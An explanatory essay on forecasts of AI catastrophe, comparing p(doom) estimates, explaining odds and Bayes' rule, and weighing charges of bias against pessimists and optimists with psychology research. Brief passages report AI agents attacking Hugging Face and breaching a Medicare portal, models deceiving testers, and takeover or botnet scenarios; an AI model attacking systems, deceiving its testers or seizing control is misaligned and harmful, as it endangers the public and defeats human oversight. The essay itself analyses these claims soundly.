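# Bias and forecasts of AI catastrophe: why pessimism is blamed on the forecaster, and how to judge predictions of the worst outcome

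## What AI-risk pessimists predict and what makes a forecast one-sided

Some researchers, executives and writers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI-risk pessimists put the probability of AI causing a catastrophe for humanity anywhere from about 10% to near certainty. AI-risk sceptics think the probability is very low or that nobody can put a meaningful number on it. People informally call this probability p(doom), and often quote it without giving a date or defining "doom".

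The dispute over AI risk is partly about the forecasters themselves. Many sceptics hold that pessimists' beliefs come from their interests, temperament or community rather than from the evidence. This charge of bias is hard to judge without knowing what the pessimists have predicted, and their predictions differ more than a reader of the headlines would expect.

### The statements of September 2026

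On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first long stage of training a language model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted his complaint that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than any human and can build better versions of itself. His most repeated line, which included no probability, was that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears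 a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his stock would have vested.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The day after the resignation, he wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was Hubinger's own estimate, not the company's, and that he later called the risk from present models low. Prospect reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a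 Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 12 September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. The essay never names Coxon, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found that it makes the same diagnosis point by point. Anderson Cooper of CNN then asked Amodei to put a percentage on the risk. According to the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and thought there was some chance of things going wrong, but "not all that high". He declined to give a single figure. He said he used to give one because it was easy, but a 10% chance sounds like a roll of the dice, and he preferred to ask which paths lead to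 which results. He considered the risk very low on the right path and higher than 10% on the wrong one. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* also reports his warning that going too slowly would raise the risk again by leaving the technology to the wrong people.

A politician might give an answer like that to dodge the question, and perhaps Amodei was dodging it. But the arithmetic behind it is sound. An overall probability is an average over the paths, weighted by how likely each path is:

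P(catastrophe) = P(right path) × P(catastrophe, given the right path) + P(wrong path) × P(catastrophe, given the wrong path)

In an invented example, the risk is 5% on the right path and 25% on the wrong one. A forecaster who gives the wrong path a one-in-four chance arrives at 10% overall, and one who gives it a three-in-four chance arrives at 20%. They agree completely about the technology but disagree about what governments and companies will do, and their p(doom) figures alone don't show this.

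### Estimates that do not measure the same thing

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Commentators usually quote Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at near zero and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, at about 99%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists five well-known people whose estimates fall in between, with no date or time span beside any of them.

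A few forecasters are more exact. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, gave three public lectures in 2026. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Justin Helps, who runs the science channel Primer, gave separate figures for two dates in an interview with Shapira, in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*.

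| Forecaster | Figure | Date of estimate | Time span | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | near zero | varies | none | "doom", undefined | widely quoted |
| Sam Altman | above 0% | none given | none | "doom", undefined | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | none given | none | "doom", undefined | Shendruk |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | none given | none | "doom", undefined | Shendruk |
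| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | September 2026 | next decade | AI kills all humans | Stanciuc |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | 2026 | none | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest and easiest route | Christiano |
| Justin Helps | 5% and 70% | none given | by 2040 and by 2100 | "doom", in the sense of AI killing humanity | Shapira |
| Dan Hendrycks | above 80% | none given | none | "doom", undefined | Shendruk |
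| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | none given | none | "doom", undefined | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy | about 99% | varies | none agreed | "doom", undefined | widely quoted |

Most of these rows cannot be ranked against each other. Christiano's 50% covers only the world in which developers take the fast and easy route, and it is for a takeover, which could leave people alive, so it can't be read as five times Hubinger's 10%. Altman's "above 0%" excludes almost nothing. The rows without a time span might refer to this decade or to all of the future, and a risk that is small over ten years can be large over a hundred.

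A rough comparison suggests that Hubinger is more pessimistic than Helps about the near term, despite Helps's much higher figure of 70%. Helps gives only a 5% chance of doom by 2040, while Hubinger gives at least 10% for a period ending around 2036. Nearly all of the risk Helps predicts falls between 2040 and the end of the century.

Small errors in the time span matter too. Shendruk restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", but if the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. (Hubinger presumably does not think it is constant, since he expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet.) Forecasts also go out of date. The economist Noah Smith debated the subject in December 2025 and later explained in an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that his p(doom) had risen about tenfold, so any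 list that still used his old number would badly misstate his view.

The starkest prediction in print is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, it will kill every human being. This claim is conditional, so a reader could accept it and still have a low p(doom) by believing that nobody will build a superintelligence, or that nobody will until the methods are much better.

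### Odds, evidence and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely someone thinks an event is. Odds express this as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 50% is 1 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1.

Odds are convenient because they make it easy to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a person. The rule for this, Bayes' rule, is a single multiplication:

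odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is irrelevant, however vivid it is.

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen. In comparable kitchens, say, a fire breaks out on one evening in 1,000. That frequency is the base rate, and it gives starting odds of 1 to 999. The alarm sounds in 90% of fires, and also on 2% of evenings without one, mostly because of toast. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 divided by 2, or 45, and the new odds are 45 to 999, which is a probability of a little over 4%. It is still almost certainly toast. (Anyone sensible goes to look.)

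Suppose a neighbour then rings to say she can see smoke, and that such a call is 20 times as likely if there is a fire. Multiplying again gives odds of 900 to 999, or a probability of about 47%. But the second multiplication is valid only if the alarm and the call are independent apart from their connection with a fire. If burnt toast set off the alarm and also made the smoke she saw, the calculation counts the toast twice. Agreement among experts can be double-counted in the same way, so how much Hinton's support adds to Hubinger's estimate depends on how independently the two men reached their views.

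Human extinction has no base rate. Shendruk contrasts the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation records, with a p(doom), which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that nobody has measured the probability of extinction. Without an agreed base rate, each forecaster has to choose the starting odds by judgement, so two people who interpret all the evidence the same way will still reach very different estimates if their starting odds were very different. That is a good reason to distrust the precision of the figures, but a weaker reason to call them meaningless, because someone who says 10% and someone who says 0.1% have a real disagreement and ought to act differently.

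The usual way to check forecasts against outcomes is to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should occur. A single forecast of extinction cannot show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, so the evidence has to come from their forecasts on other questions.

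### Three meanings of "one-sided"

Critics who call a forecast of disaster one-sided may object to its probability estimate, its supporting argument, or a scenario that was never meant as a forecast.

An extreme probability is the easiest sign of a one-sided forecast to spot. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy put the probability of catastrophe at 95% or 99%, which leaves at most 5% for all other futures combined, including those in which alignment proves manageable or governments stop the race. LeCun's estimate of near zero is extreme in the opposite direction. Estimates this extreme can be right, since everyone is rightly near certain of many things, but each needs a great deal of evidence.

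Hubinger's estimate is not extreme. "More than 10%" sets no upper limit, so a person who privately thought 60% could write it truthfully, but the natural reading is a figure not far above 10%. On that reading, AI will probably not have killed everyone by 2036, with a chance of nearly nine in ten. The estimate is alarming because the stakes are so high. With more than 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing all of them is equivalent, on average, to over 800 million deaths. Moving someone from 1% to 10% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11, while moving them from 10% to 95% takes further evidence with a ratio of 171. Leaving aside the missing time spans, Hubinger is therefore much closer in odds terms to a sceptic at 1% than to Yudkowsky.

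An argument can be selective whatever probability it supports. Suppose a writer starts from 1% and presents three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to about 21%. If the writer has left out contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of one ninth, the probability should be about 3%, even though every statement the writer made was true.

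Scott Alexander's forecast of when AI will arrive considers both sides. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines artificial general intelligence as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then lists reasons it might come sooner, such as AI speeding up AI research, and reasons it might come later, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028. He also leaves some probability that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. Still, a list of reasons that all point one way does not prove that its author hid the rest, because even an honest case can look lopsided, as one that smoking causes cancer would.

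Worst-case scenarios often describe what could happen without predicting that it will. Engineers design dams for floods they never expect to see, and nobody calls them pessimists. In his September essay, Amodei considered the OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Infobae, he estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those, could seize the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This estimate describes what such agents could do, not how likely anyone is to release them. Christiano's lectures both describe how a takeover might unfold and give even odds that one will. Readers can test the description by asking whether each step is possible and what guarding against it would require, but supporting the odds takes evidence that the whole sequence is likely.

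Someone might say, as Coxon did, that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade whether they thought the probability was 1% or 60%. The ambiguity soon disappeared in retellings. A columnist in The Irish Times wrote that Coxon himself had put the probability at about 10% and that Amodei had publicly agreed.

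## Who says the pessimists are biased, and who says it of the optimists

Many people who heard Coxon's warning in September asked what he and his colleagues stood to gain instead of whether he was right. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* reported that some called it a marketing ploy. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described the same reaction among mostly left-leaning critics, who assumed the companies just wanted to scare everyone. The site's writer thought the critics might be right but had accepted this explanation too easily.

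Critics accuse pessimists of bias in several ways, and some of these accusations conflict. One is that executives exaggerate the danger to raise money, which they could do without believing in it. Another is that bad reasoning habits have led a whole community to believe fully in the danger. A critic who makes both accusations against the same person has to explain how that person can be pretending to believe something and also be sincerely deluded about it.

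### Alarm as marketing

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now teaches AI and invests in it, describes commercial motives for promoting fear of AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. Investors may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and Ng says a few entrepreneurs have raised interest that way. Companies that train large models have also pressed governments to put heavy rules on their competitors, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fear also brings a company inexpensive publicity and lets it present its own product as the safe one. Someone who persuades lawmakers to impose safety rules can then sell companies help in following them. Ng says a prominent backer of SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had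 this conflict of interest.

The charge is more convincing if it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Suppose investors prefer founders who think their product will transform the world, for good or ill, to founders who think it will be a useful office tool. The first group would raise more money and run the biggest companies. The industry's leaders would then be unusually alarmed, and their alarm would be sincere.

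A writer for Defector, an employee-owned website, doubted that they do mean it. With the possible exception of Coxon, the people who predict extinction mostly go on working for the companies that they say might cause it. On this view the insiders do not want anyone to halt or slow AI. They want the public to accept it as inevitable, so that the argument moves from whether to build it to how. (The writer did allow that they might truly believe AI could kill everyone.)

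Staying in the job is weak evidence of insincerity. Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, and someone who expects the companies to build superintelligence anyway has a good reason to keep doing that work. Amodei also publicly asked for a slowdown within days of the posts that had annoyed Defector's writer, which contradicts the claim that insiders don't want one. A suspicious reader can reply that a slowdown binding everyone would benefit a company already near the front, and Ng's point about competitors gives that suspicion some basis.

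Marketing may well explain some of what executives say about their own products, but other conduct is harder to explain that way. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Calling a model too dangerous to sell might be good advertising for a week or two, but an unreleased model earns nothing and customers can go to a rival. Noah Smith, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, lists researchers who gave up their jobs over safety. Hinton left Google in 2023, which marketing does not explain. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and said the company was behaving irresponsibly, which is poor advertising for it. William Saunders and Steve Adler did something similar, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in 2026, before Coxon.

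### Attention, praise and consistency

Ng's other explanation doesn't depend on commercial motives. He says he has watched people start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, get attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. Commitment and consistency bias then makes them reluctant to lower their estimates, because people feel obliged to stick to what they have already said in public.

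Defector's writer suspects that the rewards include the "ego gratification" of believing that humanity's fate depends on one's work. Talking Points Memo describes the September exchanges among current and former lab employees as a sort of contest in which each gives an estimate, high ones impress more than low ones, and anything above 50% is "ballsy".

If Ng is right, estimates should rise with the forecaster's fame and rarely fall. Amodei does not fit this very well. His older estimate was 10–25%, but in September, when he was getting more attention than ever, he called the chance "not all that high". One person's estimates are weak evidence, though, and a rising estimate would be just as hard to interpret, because AI became much more capable during the same years that pessimists gained attention.

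Ng says the motives behind any specific person's actions are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do and rarely makes the issue personal. He would like people to declare their motives, and he declares his own enthusiasm for open source. Although his letter is about his opponents' psychology, he ends it by saying that arguments on the substance carry the most weight. He is right, because an incentive to exaggerate doesn't prove that anybody did.

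### A community that prizes cleverness

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to how the pessimists reason. The political writer Richard Hanania published a 2023 email exchange with him about AI in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. In it, Pinker complained of a "bad epistemic habit" that he thinks the pessimists share with parts of two overlapping movements, the rationalists, who try to think better by correcting their own biases, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that they start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until they are far beyond anything experience could support. The blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the passage in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, commenting that Pinker was harsh but not far from the blogger's own view.

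Pinker turns this criticism of an argument into a charge of bias when he calls the habit an "occupational hazard" of a community that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower. Members of a group that admires cleverness earn more respect for producing long deductions than for knowing how factories, armies or laboratories work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, similarly complains that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come, and Talking Points Memo endorses his complaint. The site's writer also blames venture capital, where investors back ten small teams with fantastic plans, knowing that most are nonsense, because one might succeed. People who work in that world get used to unlimited outcomes and casual probabilities.

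The arithmetic of long chains supports Pinker up to a point. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Someone who finds each step plausible and concludes that the ending is probable has made the mistake he describes. But a 26% chance of catastrophe is still pessimistic. It is far below Yudkowsky's 95% but above Hubinger's 10%, so a chain like this one counts against only Yudkowsky's estimate.

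Unlike the marketing story, this version of the charge covers people who have nothing to sell, but it still leaves out many pessimists. Smith cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of thousands of AI researchers. The median respondent gave human extinction, or something about as bad, a probability of 5–10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was between 15% and 20%. Most of these people are unlikely to have picked up their views from rationalists, and Hinton reached his after a career in neural networks. Pinker's diagnosis therefore can't explain why so many researchers outside the rationalist community say 5% or 10%, though it might explain why some estimates inside it climb to 95%.

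### Inherited stories and the machine god

The essayist in Prospect thinks that both the forecasters and their audience have absorbed an old story. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* were early versions. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek set the story in a factory in his play *RUR*, where mass-produced workers called robots, from a Czech word for forced labour, rebel and wipe out humanity. *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* later retold it. On this view, that is why the *Newsnight* presenter had no questions ready and could only say "Wow" when Hinton backed Hubinger's figure.

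According to this essayist, AI companies exploit the plot by cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build machines that nobody else can comprehend, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. If so, their claims could be both marketing and sincere. The theory would also group the pessimists with the industry's enthusiasts, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. But it doesn't easily explain the essayist's own earlier examples, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of Stephen Hawking, since neither man was selling a chatbot.

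Other critics see something closer to religion. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that had breached a Medicare portal. Korman considers such mundane dangers the real ones, and thinks the laboratories' "fixation on a coming machine god" is making them worse. Defector's writer brings up Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future all-powerful AI punishes everyone who foresaw its arrival and did not help to build it. It would then be prudent to start serving the AI now. This sounds much like a sermon about hell, but the writer is angry about the fatalism. People who reason this way treat the machine's arrival as settled and leave humanity nothing to do except adapt.

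That may be a fair description of some executives, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Defector's writer also mocks the idea that Autocorrect will exterminate humanity, but Coxon fears later systems and never suggested that Autocorrect would do this.

### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Pinker and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, quarreled publicly over the bias charge. They had already disagreed about AI in emails that Aaronson (2022) described in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, and Alexander by its abilities.

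On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. In another post that day, Alexander listed what he believed Pinker had said about the pessimists, or helped others to say. Almost all the claims he listed were about the pessimists rather than AI: that they fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, that they are insensitive to people with nearer worries, that they are paranoid, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

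In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the challenge, calling formal debates a spectator sport that reduces a complex issue to two sides and rewards zingers. He said bets should be on verifiable predictions, not on swaying an audience. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied ever having publicly disagreed with him or called him names. He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", and said a rationalist should be able to tell an attack on an idea from an attack on a person.

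That distinction is sound, but Pinker's 2023 remarks fall between the two. When he wrote of a bad habit and an occupational hazard, he was criticising a community, and Alexander is one of its best-known members. Alexander can reasonably suppose that Pinker meant him too, even though Pinker may be telling the truth when he says he never criticised Alexander.

Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relayed a report by The Decoder. He still thought the risk of extinction was exaggerated, because scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously,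 and wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight.

The consistency bias Ng describes could explain Pinker's position as easily as any pessimist's, because Pinker has been a public sceptic since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). His admission is only weak evidence against that explanation, since he kept his conclusion after giving up one of its premises.

Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that stage debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had never proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", and wanted to read it back to him in front of an audience and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He answered Pinker's arguments before attacking his honour. Pinker had objected that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that extends from animals through humans to an all-knowing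 machine. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will at some point pass humans, and that his case requires nothing more philosophical than this. He also accused Pinker of having doubted each new round of progress since 2019.

In an earlier essay, excerpted on the quotations page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander told readers who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over AI that respect was the wrong thing to ask about. He said they should treat Pinker as a black box that produces arguments, evaluate each one, and throw away the bad ones.

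The quarrel continued into November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which Pinker (2026) used "Really? Really?" as a heading of his own. Under it he quoted *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with a dozen biological weapons. He also noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at one in five in one post and one in three in another. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a spoof in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". The phrase is a charge of temperamental bias, since it implies that the numbers measure only how the forecaster feels. Robbins also observes, seriously, that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

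### The same charge against the optimists

Pessimists also accuse optimists of bias, and much more money is at stake in that accusation. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible can build faster, and an investor who thinks so can put in more money. People who find AI frightening are also less likely to found an AI company, so founders will tend to have fewer doubts. Optimists have inherited a story too, one in which, according to Prospect's essayist, technical progress is practically a law of nature.

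Shapira links to a report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. His first donation is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI spreads alarm to get its competitors regulated, since he was helping to fund the opposite campaign, although people within a large company can want different things.

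Some pessimists see the charge of bias as a political tactic. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* in October that opponents of the growing concern about AI were relying mainly on personal attacks against anyone associated with AI safety, especially effective altruists. He belongs to the side under attack, and he too is making a claim about other people's motives.

The most detailed argument about money concerned two small organisations. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. Mechanize is a startup that builds training environments for AI models and hopes eventually to automate all work. When Mechanize's founders published a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reader suspected motivated reasoning because they stood to profit from faster AI. Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion you want shape how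 you search for and weigh the evidence.

Another reader objected that the same argument applies to both sides. By this reader's account, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the donations that fund those salaries would stop if they announced that the risk was low. American charities have to disclose what they pay their leaders, which leaves MIRI open to this kind of scrutiny. Private startups don't have to, and most of their founders' reward, if any, will come from the value of their shares.

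MIRI's defenders argued that the salaries were ordinary for the industry. They said a researcher on OpenAI's team for severe risks could start at $310,000 to $460,000, not counting shares. Soares, who used to work at Microsoft and Google, could easily go back to a job like that, they said, and Mechanize's founders might become billionaires if the company succeeded. The critics replied that $600,000 is a lot of money by almost any other standard, including that of most academic research.

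Yudkowsky himself said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI pay, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for a direct attempt to build advanced AI, that making it safe might be a separate problem. In the early 2020s he announced that the technical work would not be finished in time and that MIRI would mostly warn the public instead. This is good evidence that his donors tolerate changes of direction, but both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show whether the donors would keep funding MIRI if it declared the danger over.

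One of Mechanize's founders conceded that money was a more plausible influence on him than on Yudkowsky, because he stood to make far more of it. But he pointed to hundreds of posts and comments, going back to at least 2023, in which he had doubted the case for AI risk before he had a company to profit from. He did not think money explained Yudkowsky's views either. He argued that people's social circles influence them much more than money does, citing billionaires who campaign for higher taxes.

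If the test is whether the opinion came before the money, both men pass. Another participant doubted that passing this test could show that anyone was unbiased. This person said that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will give up a lot of money to protect their self-image.

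## How motives could push a forecaster towards the worst case

A good deal of psychological research supports the participant who distrusted the money test. But most of it shows people reasoning towards good news, which makes the charge against the AI-risk pessimists harder to support.

### How people reason towards a conclusion

The standard account of motivated reasoning is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

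People usually judge better when they want to be accurate. Those who know that they will have to justify their judgement rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and are less overconfident, but only if they know this before they see the information. Wanting to be right also doesn't help people who have no better method to use.

Someone with a directional goal, a wish to reach a particular conclusion, still tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and may combine these into new theories. If the case looks good enough, they accept it, without realising that they have consulted only part of what they know. Had they wanted the opposite conclusion, they would have remembered other things. Kunda's example is a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically, recalls past successes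 more readily than failures, and works out why someone with their personality is bound to do well.

The same could happen with AI. An engineer who hopes AI is safe might accurately remember all the technologies that people once feared for no reason, and a researcher who hopes that a career of warnings was worthwhile might just as accurately remember every experiment in which a model deceived its testers.

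Kunda stresses that people usually give up a conclusion they want if they can't build a respectable case for it. But careful thought doesn't remove the bias. In one study she reviews, students with a strong personal interest in the legal drinking age thought harder than other students about the arguments on both sides, but also found more fault with the arguments they disliked. A long, well-researched case about AI, for or against, could be biased in the same way.

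Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) found that people also demand more proof of conclusions they don't like. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes two of their experiments. In one, people took what they were told was a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for it to turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who were hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In the other, people judged a student's intelligence from pieces of information that they uncovered one at a time, most of them unfavourable. Those who liked the student kept looking for something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

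People ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one, according to *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002). The researchers gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and told them whether they scored high or low. The students then tested a claim that everyone with a high score (or, for some students, a low score) had died early. They saw four cards, each with a person's score on one side and an early or late death on the other, and chose two to turn over. Most people fail this kind of puzzle because they forget to look for a counterexample, which here meant turning over the card marked "late death". Only 10% of the students chose the right cards when the claim was about other people's scores, compared with 46% when it implied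 that they would die young themselves.

People can reason better about a claim when they don't want it to be true. Badly wanting the case for AI catastrophe to be wrong may help a sceptic find real flaws in it, and having a reputation to protect may help a pessimist find real flaws in arguments that catastrophe is unlikely.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of this involves motives at all. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Both groups found more faults in the study that contradicted their view. They might have wanted to protect their opinions, but they might also have thought that a surprising result probably came from a bad study, which is often sensible. Edwards and Smith (1996) also attribute unequal scrutiny to people's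 prior beliefs.

Kunda tried to separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described serious risks. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same prior beliefs about coffee. This is fairly good evidence that a motive affected the women's judgment. Researchers can't make the same comparison as neatly with AI, because extinction would kill everyone and so there is no unthreatened group to compare against.

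### Why anyone would want to believe in disaster

On this evidence, motivated reasoning should make people complacent about AI. Almost everyone would prefer to live, and most pessimists have families and plans for their old age. We would expect them to hold out for better news, as the people who kept watching the strip of paper did.

Kunda's definition of a motive can resolve this puzzle. She means a wish to reach a particular conclusion, which can differ from a wish for that conclusion to come true. A forecaster can dread extinction and still want to conclude that it is likely, because that conclusion would make them look perceptive, justify an earlier choice or help them keep their friends. The charge of bias holds only if the forecaster has a motive of this kind and it is stronger than their wish to survive.

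Negativity bias is the easiest explanation for critics to give. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) proposes that humans and other animals generally give bad things more weight than good ones. When people combine good and bad features into one judgement, the result is more negative than the sum of the parts. As events approach, bad ones also come to seem worse faster than good ones come to seem better, so a disaster forecast for this decade should be especially gripping. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) adds that people process bad information more thoroughly than good.

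This bias explains why warnings get attention, but it explains much less about who issues them. If everyone has it, so does Yann LeCun, whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe is near zero. The bias also concerns how much bad things matter to people, not how probable they seem. Someone might confuse the two and report a high probability of catastrophe because the thought of it is so upsetting. This is plausible, but these papers don't show that AI forecasters do it. People who examine bad news more thoroughly might also judge it more accurately.

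The wish to look clever is a better candidate. Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, showed people negative and positive book reviews, including some she had edited to change only the verdict. Readers liked the negative reviewers less but thought they were more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review more highly. One sample had just 55 students, according to Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014), but Amabile told the journalist that readers rated the harsh reviewer smarter "by a lot".

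A forecaster who predicts catastrophe might enjoy the same advantage as Amabile's harsh reviewer. But so might a sceptic who dismisses the case for AI risk, since the sceptic resembles that reviewer at least as closely. This weakens the charge of bias against pessimists. Cynics enjoy a similar advantage. Stavrova and Ehlebracht, in *The cynical genius illusion*, define cynicism as the belief that self-interest is ultimately behind everything people do. In four studies, members of the public tended to think that cynics were cleverer. Three more studies, with data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, found that cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability. The claim that AI companies talk about extinction only to sell their products is cynical in this sense, and probably makes the person who says it look shrewd.

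Some people expect the worst as a way of coping. In the 1980s Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor used the term "defensive pessimism" for students who usually did well on tests but expected to do badly on every one, and used the worry to prepare. A safety researcher could use a high estimate of catastrophe in the same way, to keep working. But the strategy makes sense only for someone who can affect the result, so it should produce alarm along with plans to act. It fits a pessimist like Hubinger, who works on the problem, better than one who thinks the technical work will come too late. Norem and Cantor's students were also predicting their own marks, so it is a guess that the habit carries over to forecasts about the whole world.

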